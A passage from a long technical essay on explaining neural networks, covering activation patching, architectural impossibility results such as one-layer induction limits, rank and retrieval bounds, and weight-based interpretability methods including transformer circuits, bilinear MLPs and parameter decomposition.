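The second program has no obvious equivalent of this experiment. We could get an output of 10 by changing the input to (5, 3), whose sum is 8 and whose difference is 2, but that would change x, whereas the patch changed m₁ and left x at (3, 1). In the second program we can't change the sum of the inputs without changing an input, so the sum isn't a further variable through which x₂ could act. The claim about two cancelling routes is therefore true of the first program and false of the second, although both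 compute the same function.

### Attention without an attention matrix

A similar difference arises in the software that runs language models. For each word in a text, an attention head computes a set of weights, one for each word it can draw on, and uses them to take an average. (These weights change with the input, so they are activations in the sense used so far.) Researchers often inspect or patch the full table of these weights, called the *attention matrix*. For a text of 10,000 words, the matrix has 100 million entries, so storing it takes a lot of memory. FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention, gets the same result without storing the full matrix.

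Suppose a head averages over three words with values of 8, 2 and 4 and raw scores of 1, 2 and 1. The ordinary method divides each score by the total, 4, to get attention weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is then 0.25·8 + 0.5·2 + 0.25·4 = 4.

FlashAttention's method, somewhat simplified, is to keep two running totals, one of score times value and one of the scores alone.

| After word | Total of score × value | Total of scores |
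|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 |

At the end it divides 16 by 4 and gets 4. It never computes the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so researchers who want to patch them have to run the model with other software that does.

Suppose they do, and set the second weight to zero. The output falls from 4 to 2 + 0 + 1 = 3. This time there is a corresponding change in the fast program. If we leave out the 4 that the second word adds to the first total, but keep its score of 2 in the second total, the result is 12/4 = 3. The input, the scores and the values all stay as they were. (Changing the weight to 0.25 instead would be more awkward, because the right adjustment depends on a final total that the program hasn't reached yet.)

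So there is more reason to call the attention weight real in the fast program than to call m₁ real in the program that computes (AB)x. No part of the machine holds the weight, 0.5, but other numbers in the run determine it. The second word adds 4 to the first total, its value is 2, and the scores add up to 4, so its weight is 4/(2 × 4) = 0.5. As with the variable B1 and its two hidden units, an explanation that cites the weight describes causes, but it also includes a claim about what determines the weight.

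Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of faithfulness can't distinguish the two attention programs if it compares only the results of each layer, because both pass 4 to the next step. If it required a match within the layer, it would distinguish them, and then an explanation in terms of attention weights could be faithful to the researchers' copy of a model and unfaithful to the copy the public uses.

### What each view has to accept

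The function view is consistent with every result in these examples, but on this view, which variables are real depends on which formula we choose. There is no mathematical reason to prefer one formula, since A(Bx) and (AB)x are equal. We also can't treat all formulas as equally good, because then it would be both true and false that x₂ affects the output by two routes. On the function view, a patch shows how the chosen function differs from one particular alternative, and it explains what a machine printed only if we add that the machine was working properly.

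The causal view has to accept that variables belong to a way of running the network. The result of patching one program applies to another only if the second allows a corresponding change, and the view can't count every change as corresponding. Sutter and others (2025) prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a network that performs a task implements *every* algorithm for that task if we may re-describe its activations in any reversible way. Geiger and colleagues are inclined to accept even these implementations, since each gives a recipe for controlling the network. But they think that for predicting behaviour on new inputs we should prefer descriptions close to how the system itself works. This is sensible, though it means that what we count as a real variable depends partly on the explanation's purpose.

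Some explanations don't depend on the choice of program. In both programs x₂ doesn't affect y, and one can explain this by pointing out that the entry for x₂ in AB is zero. This explanation applies even to the program that computes A(Bx), which never stores that entry, because A(Bx) always equals (AB)x.

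## What an architecture makes impossible or inevitable

The explanation of why x₂ doesn't affect y still relies on the weights. Other explanations rely only on the architecture, so they apply to every network that has it, trained or untrained.

### One unit per layer

*Topological explanations of deep neural networks* (Rabiza, 2026) presents a very small example from Chris Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) as a non-causal explanation. The inputs are numbers between −1 and 1. Class A runs from −1/3 to 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. The network classifies an input by comparing the final value it computes with a threshold.

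Suppose every layer has one unit, which multiplies the incoming number by a weight, adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU that never decreases as its input increases. A positive weight keeps the numbers in order and a negative weight reverses them. So however many layers there are, the final value either never falls or never rises as x increases, and the value for 0 lies between the values for −1 and 1 or equals one of them. But a correct classification would put −1 and 1 on one side of the threshold and 0 on the other, so no such network can classify every input correctly.

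Two units are enough to separate class A from class B. The two-unit network from the beginning computes |x|, which is at most 1/3 in class A and at least 2/3 in class B, so the threshold can be set at 1/2.

The argument explains why every one-unit network fails, and it also shows how accurate such a network can be at best. If the inputs are spread evenly over the two classes, even the best threshold misclassifies one side of class B, which is a quarter of the inputs. The weights determine which side, so the architecture alone can't explain why a particular network put 0.8 in class A.

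In two dimensions, Olah's example is a disc surrounded by a ring. Layers with two tanh units can't separate them. Because tanh is smooth and always increasing, a layer with an invertible weight matrix stretches and bends the plane without tearing or folding it, so the ring still surrounds the disc and no straight line can separate them. If the matrix isn't invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and parts of the disc land on top of parts of the ring. A network that Olah trained on this task still classified 80% of the points correctly, and the architecture explains only why it didn't reach 100%, not why it got as high as 80%.

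*Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves a more general result. If no layer has more units than the network has inputs, the inputs that the network assigns to a class always form one connected piece. This holds for several activation functions, including leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. In Olah's one-dimensional example, class B is in two pieces, so no such network can classify it correctly. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, consider two rings linked like a chain in three dimensions. A linear final layer can separate the rings only if earlier layers have unlinked them, and stretching and bending cannot unlink them without making them collide. A narrow ReLU network therefore has to fold the space.

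### Could and would

Rabiza fits the one-dimensional example to a schema for topological explanation, which requires a claim about what would otherwise have happened. Rabiza's claim is that with two or more hidden units the network *would* classify the data accurately. This is too strong, because a second unit only makes accurate classification possible. If we change the output weight on h2 to −1, the two-unit network returns x instead of its absolute value and fails as badly as a one-unit network.

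Rabiza also infers a general rule that n-dimensional datasets need n + 1 units in the hidden layer. But one unit would be enough for one-dimensional data if class A were the negative numbers and class B the positive ones. In other cases, n + 1 units are too few. Suppose five intervals alternate between the classes, so that the output has to cross the threshold four times. With two ReLU units in a single hidden layer, the graph of the output has at most three straight pieces, and each piece crosses the threshold at most once, so the output can cross it at most three times.

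A one-unit network that fails could have succeeded with a second unit, but it would not necessarily have done so. This difference affects what the architecture explains. Reutlinger's theory requires that the fact being explained would not have held if the explaining facts had been different in some way. A particular network's failure may not meet this requirement, because the network might have failed even with a second unit. But the requirement is met if we are explaining why *no* choice of weights succeeds, since some choice would have succeeded with a second unit. We are then explaining a fact about what is possible, as we were with stable orbits.

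An architecture can therefore explain a failure without reference to the weights, since a particular network can't do what no network of its form can do, but it can't explain a success in the same way. Olah trained a network with several layers that separated two slightly entangled spirals, and another that failed on spirals that were more entangled. Separating the spirals is technically possible for such networks, so to explain the second network's failure we would have to look at its training.

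### Reordering the words

The architecture can also guarantee things. Suppose an attention head has no information about word positions and can draw on any word. Its input is a table X with one row per word. From X it computes three more tables, the *queries* Q, *keys* K and *values* V, each by applying the same weights to every row. The head compares each query with each key to get a table of scores, QKᵀ. It then turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention matrix A, and the head outputs AV.

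Now put the words in a different order. In matrix terms, we multiply X by a *permutation matrix* P, which only rearranges rows:

- The tables become PQ, PK and PV.
- The scores become PQ(PK)ᵀ = P(QKᵀ)Pᵀ.
- The attention matrix becomes PAPᵀ, since rearranging the scores only rearranges the weights.
- The output becomes PAPᵀPV = PAV, because PᵀP changes nothing.

So f(PX) = P f(X), which means that reordering the words only reorders the outputs. The other main building block of a transformer processes each word separately, so the same is true of the whole network. Its state at the full stop is therefore the same for "dog bites man." and "man bites dog.", and so is its prediction of what comes next, no matter how it is trained.

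(The rule that the weights in each row add up to 1 also has a consequence. A head can't attend to nothing, which may be why many trained heads put most of their attention on the first word, a pattern known as an attention sink.)

Most language models use a *causal mask*, which lets each word draw only on itself and earlier words. The derivation fails for these models because the permitted connections stay in the same positions when we rearrange the words. Suppose, for example, that three words have the values 4, 2 and 6, and that each layer replaces each word's value with the average of the values that word can use.

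| Input | After one masked layer | Last position after two masked layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 6 | 4, 3, 4 | 3.67 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |

After one layer, the last position has the value 4 in both cases, because it averages over every word and an average doesn't depend on order. The second layer averages values that already depend on order, so the results differ. A masked network without position information could therefore distinguish the two sentences at the full stop with two layers but not with one. Whether it would depends on its weights.

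### More outputs than dimensions

A language model has a limited vocabulary of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it scores each one by multiplying the d numbers in its final state by that token's d weights and adding the products. If we put the scores for many texts in a table, with a row for each text and a column for each token, the table is the product of a matrix with d columns and a matrix with d rows. Its rank is therefore at most d, so some set of at most d columns is enough to compute all the rest. Models have far more than d tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently.

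With d = 1, this can prevent a token from ever ranking first. Suppose three tokens have the weights 1, 2 and 5. The token with weight 5 has the highest score when the state is positive, and the token with weight 1 does when it is negative, so the token with weight 2 never ranks first. Changing the weights doesn't help, because one of the three will always be in the middle. The middle token can rank first only if the model also adds different constants to the scores.

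With d = 2 the architecture no longer prevents any token from ranking first. If the tokens' weights are arranged as points around a circle, each token ranks first when the state points in its direction. But particular weights can still keep a token from ranking first. Let "cat" have the weights (2, 0), "dog" (0, 2) and "pet" (1, 1). If the state is (s, t), their scores are 2s, 2t and s + t. The score of "pet" is always the average of the other two, so it can never be higher than both. If training changed the weights of "pet" to (1.5, 1.5), it would rank first whenever s and t were equal and positive. So the explanation of why "pet" never ranks first with its original weights has to cite those weights.

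The architecture restricts which tokens can be the top two more than which can be the top one. With four tokens spaced around a circle, the two highest scores always belong to neighbours, so only four of the six pairs are possible, and the two pairs of opposite tokens are ruled out.

### Retrieving documents

Many search systems store each document as a list of d numbers, its *embedding*, convert a query into another such list, and return the k documents with the highest scores. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) ask how large d must be for every set of k documents out of n to be the answer to some query. They also require every document in the set to outscore every document outside it by a margin of at least 2γ.

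If two queries return different sets, some document i is only in the first set and some document j is only in the second. The first query scores i at least 2γ above j, and the second scores j at least 2γ above i. Since all the embeddings have length 1, the two queries must be at least 2γ apart. If we pick one query for each possible set, the balls of radius γ around these queries don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the radius to the power d, so the number of possible sets can't exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d.

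With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, the minimum is 52 dimensions for sets of 10, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. With ten billion documents, sets of 1,000 require at least 7,137 dimensions, while the largest embeddings researchers use have about 4,096.

The number of dimensions needed depends on the margin. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, note that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of documents if no margin is required, so five would allow every pair. But the margin their construction guarantees is tiny, roughly one part in a hundred million for 46 documents, so a slight error in storing the numbers could spoil the result. They prove that d has to grow in proportion to k·log(n/k) to achieve the best margin possible in any number of dimensions. This is fairly good news for search engines, because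 the logarithm grows very slowly as they add documents.

Weller and colleagues also tested the limit experimentally. They optimised embeddings directly for pairs of documents, without any text, and added documents until the optimisation could no longer fit every pair. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions can handle about 4 million documents and 4,096 dimensions about 250 million, and they treat these figures as the best case for any real embedding model. But five dimensions are enough in principle, so the experiment seems to measure what their training procedure could find. Bangachev and colleagues succeeded in far fewer dimensions with a different loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce).

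For a more realistic test, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT from statements about who likes what. It has 50,000 documents and 1,000 queries such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The correct documents all come from a group of 46, and the queries cover almost every possible pair of them. Leading embedding models struggled to include 20% of the correct documents in their top 100. When the researchers removed all but the 46, the best model still ranked fewer than 60% of the correct documents in its top two. Embeddings with 12 dimensions can represent this smaller task, and that model's embeddings had 4,096. The dimension bound therefore doesn't explain this failure, although it does explain why embeddings of a fixed size can't handle every combination with a given margin as collections grow.

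In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept the document embeddings fixed on 20 datasets, including LIMIT, and searched for the best possible embedding of each query. These embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the correct documents on nearly every dataset, while the models' own query embeddings rarely retrieved more than 50%. One model learned LIMIT's training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct documents for new queries. The obstacle seems to be learning how to turn a query into the right embedding, although the researchers caution that a different training set-up might narrow the gap.

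### A quantity that training conserves

An architecture can also restrict which weights training reaches. Consider a ReLU unit with input weights a and output weight c, which adds c·ReLU(a·x) to the network's output. If we multiply a by a positive number s and divide c by s, the output stays the same, because ReLU(sz) = s·ReLU(z). Let L be the loss. It depends on the weights only through the outputs, so it stays the same too. Its rate of change as s moves away from 1 is therefore zero:

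a·∂L/∂a − c·∂L/∂c = 0

*Gradient flow* is an idealised form of training in which every weight moves continuously in the direction that reduces the loss, at a rate of −∂L/∂a for a and −∂L/∂c for c. It follows that:

d/dt(|a|² − c²) = −2(a·∂L/∂a − c·∂L/∂c) = 0

Gradient flow therefore never changes the difference between the squared size of a unit's input weights and the square of its output weight.

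A conservation law can determine where training ends. Suppose a network with one unit computes y = c·ReLU(ax), and we train it to return 3 when x is 1. Any positive a and c whose product is 3 will do. If gradient flow starts from a = 2 and c = 1, then a² − c² starts at 3 and stays there. Only one pair of positive numbers meets both conditions, about 2.20 and 1.36. Gradient flow reaches zero loss here, so we know the final weights without following the path. The conservation law alone doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

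The derivation resembles the one that linked conservation of momentum to a symmetry of the laws. It also passes a version of Lange's test for constraints, since the same quantity would have been conserved with any data and any loss that depends only on the outputs. But it holds exactly only for gradient flow, and real training takes finite steps. If L is half the squared error, a step of 0.1 times the gradient takes the weights in the example to 2.1 and 1.2, and the difference between their squares falls from 3 to 2.97. *Weight decay*, a common addition to training that pulls every weight towards zero, steadily shrinks this difference, because rescaling a unit changes the penalty. So the explanation has to include the training rule as well as the architecture.

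### Why one layer isn't enough for induction

In the *induction task*, a network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. Given "Ann Lee met Ann", the answer is "Lee". Language models contain attention heads, called *induction heads*, that do this.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer transformer can do the task on inputs of n tokens only if its size grows at least in proportion to n. Size here is the number of heads times the embedding dimension (how many numbers represent each token) times the number of bits used for each number. A two-layer transformer needs only a fixed number of heads and dimensions, and a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of n.

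The proof uses a two-player game. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know the bit at one position. Alice may send Bob one message, but she doesn't know which position he wants, so the message must contain at least k bits.

Now suppose they have a one-layer transformer that can do the induction task. They imagine an input in which each of Alice's bits follows a token chosen by Bob. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others, and the input ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1, and Bob wants the second, the input is:

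0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

At the final "?", the transformer has to output the token that followed the earlier "?". That is 0, the bit Bob wants.

Alice can help Bob work out this output without sending her whole list. As in the FlashAttention example, the output of a head is one total divided by another. Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens contribute separately to both totals, so Alice can send her share of each and Bob can add his own. The size of her message is proportional to the number of heads times the embedding dimension times the number of bits. The game is impossible unless her message is at least k bits, so the transformer has to grow with k.

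The trick fails with two layers because the first layer can copy each token to the position after it. Alice's share of the totals in the second layer would then depend on Bob's tokens, which she doesn't know.

The theorem holds even with position information, and it covers masked transformers because their last position still draws on the whole input. Under the theorem, the product of heads, embedding dimension and bits of precision must grow with input length. With 32 heads, an embedding dimension of 4,096 and 16 bits, that product is about 2 million, so the theorem doesn't exclude a one-layer transformer of that size on inputs of a few thousand tokens. It does explain why any given one-layer transformer must fail once the inputs are long enough. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports a similar limit for checking whether brackets are correctly nested. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025)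 shows that two layers are enough, even when the task is to match the last k tokens instead of one, for any k. An earlier construction used three layers.

This does not guarantee that a two-layer transformer will learn the task. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes transformers that did. Their loss fell suddenly during training, just as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99%. When the researchers removed what the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output, accuracy fell only to 99.98%. Earlier in training, those heads had contributed directly to the output. The theorem gives a reason why the first layer might not be enough, but it does not predict a sudden change.

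### Parity

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers have difficulty with parity on long inputs. Attention averages over tokens, so if the attention scores stay within fixed limits, each of n tokens gets a weight of roughly 1/n. Changing one bit in 10,000 therefore has very little effect on the output, even though it reverses the correct answer. As inputs get longer, the outputs for odd and even strings get closer together, and the model's confidence in either answer approaches 50%.

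A transformer can still compute parity under this limit, because a small difference can have the right sign, though people sometimes describe the result as a proof that it can't. In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak constructed a transformer that computes parity correctly on inputs of any length, and showed that *layer normalisation*, a standard step that rescales activations, can restore its confidence. Hahn and Mark Rofin argued in 2024 that the difficulty lies in training. For long inputs, the weights that compute parity have to be so finely tuned that small changes stop them from working, so training is unlikely to arrive at them.

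For ordinary ReLU networks, Wikum and colleagues separate computing parity from learning it very clearly. If t is the number of ones among three bits, a hidden layer of three units is enough:

y = 1 − 2·ReLU(t) + 4·ReLU(t − 1) − 4·ReLU(t − 2)

This gives 1, −1, 1 and −1 for t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each additional bit in the string requires only one more unit.

Now suppose the answer is the parity of a *hidden* selection of the bits, and a learner must work out from examples which bits were selected. If the true selection is bits 1 and 2, a learner that guesses bits 1, 2 and 3 will get the right answer whenever bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. Every other wrong guess is also right half the time. A nearly correct guess therefore scores no better on average than a completely wrong one, so the learner can't use average scores to improve its guess.

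Wikum and colleagues use this to build a retrieval task in which hidden parities of a query's keywords determine the correct documents. A small ReLU network with one hidden layer can produce perfect query embeddings. But if a learner receives only averages over the training data, the number of averages it needs to do noticeably better than chance grows exponentially with the number of keywords. This result covers gradient descent under certain conditions on precision and batch size. They admit that the task is contrived.

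The same task is easy for a learner that can examine individual examples. Each example gives a set of linear equations for the hidden selections. With 100 keywords, about 200 examples are almost certain to determine every selection, and a computer can solve the equations by elimination.

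## What can be explained from the weights alone

Once training ends, the architecture and weights fix the output for every input. In principle, a researcher could explain everything a network does without running it, as we did for the two-unit network. In a large network, however, a single weight means almost nothing by itself, because it multiplies one activation that nobody has interpreted and adds the result to another. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rewrite the weights in a form people can understand, and have had the most success where the network only multiplies and adds.

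### Where an attention head looks and what it writes

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the word's state, for each word in a text, and each layer adds to it. An attention head computes queries, keys and values from these states using three tables of weights, W_Q, W_K and W_V. A fourth table, W_O, turns the average of the values into the numbers that the head adds to a state.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that these tables matter only in pairs. Let x be the state of the word that draws information, and s the state of a word that it draws on. Then:

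- The score is (W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K s) = xᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)s.
- The head adds the attention weight times (W_O W_V)s to x.

The matrix W_QᵀW_K determines where the head attends, and W_O W_V determines what it writes. Doubling every number in W_Q and halving every number in W_K would change both matrices but not their product, so the network would behave the same. Programs don't normally compute these products because doing so would be very inefficient, but an explanation can still use them, since A(Bx) and (AB)x are equal.

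The products are easiest to read in a model whose only layer consists of attention heads. A token's state is then just its embedding, so we can also multiply in the tables that turn tokens into states and states into scores for the next token. This gives two tables for each head. The first lists how strongly any token attends to any other, and the second lists how much each token, when attended to, raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found a head that helped the model continue "K" with "nes", as in "Knesset", when "Israel" appeared earlier in the text.

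Most heads in these models seemed to copy, making a token they attend to more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues counted such heads using the *eigenvalues* of the second table. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads were copying, but Elhage and colleagues warn that the measure isn't conclusive. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 3) and (−2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's score by 1.

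### "Keep in bay"

The same tables explain a strange error. Suppose a head has learned that "keep" earlier in a text makes "in" likely to be followed by "mind", and "at" by "bay". Let "in" put 0.6 of its attention on "keep" and let "at" put 0.4 there. When a word attends to "keep", the head writes 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay". It therefore adds these amounts to the scores for the next word:

| Current word | "mind" | "bay" |
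|---|---|---|
| "in" | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| "at" | 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 | 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 |

The head raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues write the general form as f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b)·f₂(a, c), where a is the earlier word, b the current one and c the next one. Neither factor depends on all three words. When the earlier word is "keep", the values for "in" are therefore a multiple of the values for "at", so a head that raises "mind" more than "bay" after "in" must also do so after "at".

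Ablating this head on a text with "keep … in" would lower the score of "bay" by 1.2. This would show that the head causes the error in that text, and three more experiments would complete the table. But the experiments wouldn't explain why the two wrong entries accompany the two right ones, or why the same happens with other phrases. The factorisation explains both, because what the head writes depends on "keep" and not on the word that attends to it.

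The architecture alone doesn't make the error inevitable, because a model could use one head for "in mind" and another for "at bay". It could also raise "bay" after "at" by the direct route from the current word to the next, although it would then do so even in texts without "keep". The full explanation therefore needs both the weights, which show that this head raises both phrases, and the architecture, which shows that any head that does so must also raise "in bay" and "at mind". A defender of the causal view could fairly add that the architectural part describes a missing causal route, since changing the current word never changes what the head would write from "keep".

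Adding a word to the text can lower a score even when the word's entry in the tables is positive, because attention weights add up to 1 and attention to one word leaves less for the others. Suppose "bear" also occurs earlier in the text, and full attention to it adds 5 to the score of "mind". Without "keep", suppose "in" puts all its attention on "bear", so "mind" gains 5. If "keep" is added and takes 0.6 of the attention, "mind" gains only 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The factorisation explains each word's contribution, but the overall effect of adding a word also depends on which other words are present.

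Elhage and colleagues ignore layer normalisation, whose rescaling factor depends on the state itself. The head would still make its error with layer normalisation included, because a positive factor can't turn a positive contribution into a negative one, but the numbers in the tables are not final amounts. The tables are also huge, with about 2.5 billion entries each for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant database, where people can know how it works without being able to keep all of it in mind.

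### Layers that multiply

The other main building block of a transformer, the MLP layer, is harder to interpret from its weights. Its formula is W₂σ(W₁h), where σ is a function such as ReLU. Because σ comes between the two weight tables, W₁ and W₂, we can't multiply them into one. Whether a unit passes anything on depends on all its inputs together. Elhage and colleagues left these layers out because they had much less success with them.

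Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, replace the layer with one that is easier to analyse. Each unit in a *bilinear* layer multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs, (w·x)(v·x), and applies no further function. Language models with bilinear layers perform only slightly worse than those with standard layers.

Take a unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), which returns x₁x₂. We can write this as xᵀMx, where M is the symmetric matrix with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives:

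x₁x₂ = ½·((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½·((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

If one input is 1 and the other is 0, the two terms, ¼ and −¼, cancel. If both are 1, the second term is 0 and the result is 1. The eigenvectors therefore show how the unit works as an AND gate for inputs of 0 and 1.

A whole layer works the same way. We choose an output direction, such as the score for the digit 5, and add up the units' matrices, weighting each by how much its unit contributes to that score. The result is again a symmetric matrix, so the score is a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢ·x)², where the vᵢ are the matrix's eigenvectors and the λᵢ its eigenvalues. This is exact for every input. If no eigenvalue is negative, the score can't be negative either, which is the same kind of fact as the one about the two-unit network.

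Pearce and colleagues tried this on networks that classify handwritten digits. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 pick out its horizontal top stroke and its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%, and networks trained separately had very similar top eigenvectors. In networks trained without noise, some eigenvectors responded to stray pixels near the edge of the image, which revealed overfitting. The researchers also used the eigenvectors to design, without running the network, patterns that make it misread images when added to them. These patterns reduced accuracy much more than scrambled versions did.

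Another of their networks had to output "true" if an image resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The decomposition gave one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the picture, with light areas positive and dark areas negative. Squaring removes the sign, which explains why the network accepts both the picture and its negative. Other researchers had already worked out the rule from a conventional network, but they needed the data and a hint.

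The method depends more on data in language models. Pearce and colleagues studied a six-layer model trained on short stories and found a circuit that boosts words such as "good" when a word such as "not" comes before an expected negative word. Like the AND gate, it has one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). But the researchers took the input and output directions from sparse autoencoders trained on activations. They needed data to find the features, and used the weights to work out how those features interact. The two eigenvectors also only roughly approximate the feature's actual activation (correlation 0.66), and the researchers say they chose this circuit because it was a good example.

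### Splitting weights into components

Most language models aren't bilinear, and their weights serve several features at once. This arrangement, known as *superposition*, lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, and it works as long as the features rarely occur together. We can't tell from such a weight alone which part of its value serves which feature.

*Parameter decomposition* is meant to separate the jobs by writing the weights as a sum of components, each of which the network uses on only some inputs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) look for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Their first version, *attribution-based* decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then runs the network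 with only the few that matter most and trains those components to reproduce the original output.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, describe several problems with this. Every component is as large as the whole network, someone has to decide in advance how many to use per input, and gradients are often a poor guide to what matters. Their *stochastic* version takes the following steps:

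1. Write each matrix of weights as a sum of rank-one matrices, or *subcomponents*. Each one measures its input along one direction and writes along one other.
2. For each input, let a small extra network predict each subcomponent's *causal importance* g, between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between its g and 1, and run the network with the resulting weights.
4. Adjust the subcomponents and the predictions so that the output changes little, the values of g are low and the subcomponents still add up to the original weights.

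A subcomponent with g = 0 may be partly or wholly removed, while one with g = 1 always stays in full. We can see the effect of this in the two-unit network. Its input weights are 1 for h1 and −1 for h2, or (1, −1), and we can split them in many ways.

| Way of splitting (1, −1) | Needed when x = 3 | Needed when x = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) + (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| (1, 1) + (0, −2) | both | both |
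| no split | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

In the first row, suppose x is 3 and we multiply (0, −1) by some m between 0 and 1. Then h2 is ReLU(−3m), which is 0 whatever m is, so the network doesn't need this part. In the second row, removing (0, −2) leaves the weights (1, 1), so h2 becomes 3 and y becomes 6, which means the network needs both parts. The first split is better because it needs only one part per input, and its parts correspond to the two hidden units.

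All three rows add up to the same weights and compute the same function. Only ablation gives a reason to prefer the first to the second. Bushnaq and colleagues define causal importance as the extent to which one can't ablate a subcomponent without changing the output, so a causal test is part of what makes something a component. We worked out the results of these ablations in the two-unit network by arithmetic, as someone who thinks of a network as a function could point out. A language model allows far too many combinations of ablations for that, so researchers have to run a sample of them.

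The table also shows a problem that the stochastic method doesn't solve. Leaving (1, −1) whole also requires one component per input, and (1, −1) is already a rank-one matrix, so nothing in the method favors splitting it. A 2026 successor adds a penalty on frequently used subcomponents that rises slightly faster than their frequency of use. If the penalty rose as the square, for instance, one component in constant use would incur a penalty of 1, while two components each used half the time would incur a total of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

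### An adversary inside the method

This successor, described in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), also uses harsher ablations. Besides ablating supposedly unimportant subcomponents by random amounts, it searches for the partial ablations that would damage the output most. The researchers applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Excluding the tables that turn tokens into states and back, they found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text.

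For example, in the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Keeping only six subcomponents and completely removing the rest raises the probability to 0.895. These six form two simple routes. One carries the information that the princess is female, and the other detects that "lost" is likely to come before a word such as "her". But the probability falls below 0.0005 if the adversary can choose how much of the remaining subcomponents to remove, so the explanation is less complete than it looks.

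A larger set of 150 subcomponents does much better, with a probability of 0.443 under the same kind of attack. So the six are sufficient only when everything else is removed in one particular way, just as h1 was sufficient when zeros were substituted but not when values from another run were. Braun and colleagues conclude that many published circuits probably leave out much of the real computation, because the researchers who found them didn't test adversarial ablations.

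The weights alone are enough to form a good first hypothesis about some behaviour in the attention heads. The researchers multiplied query subcomponents by key subcomponents to see how strongly each pair interacts at different distances between words. One pair interacts strongly over short distances in several heads, which suggests that it makes words attend to the words just before them. When the researchers then ablated that pair's query subcomponent, attention to recent words fell sharply.

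A second pair detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is" or "seems". The interaction stays strong over long distances, so the model often attends from "is" to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. This is a little like "keep in bay", because the weights show why a whole class of mistakes occurs.

Even this measure of interaction uses some data. A positive interaction raises the attention score only if both subcomponents' activations have the same sign, so the researchers had to check which sign each one usually has. The decomposition is also imperfect. Under random ablations, the model predicts text only about as well as the original did after 27% of its training. When an adversary searches for the most damaging ablations, it does moderate damage in 20 steps and destroys the model's predictions entirely in 320. Braun and colleagues don't think complete resistance to the adversary would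 be desirable, but nobody has yet established how resistant a faithful decomposition should be.

### Networks trained to have few weights

Researchers can train a less tangled network instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code. After every training step they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit has few connections.

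They then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it while all other units were fixed at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit detects that a token is an opening quotation mark, and a second indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the information from the second.

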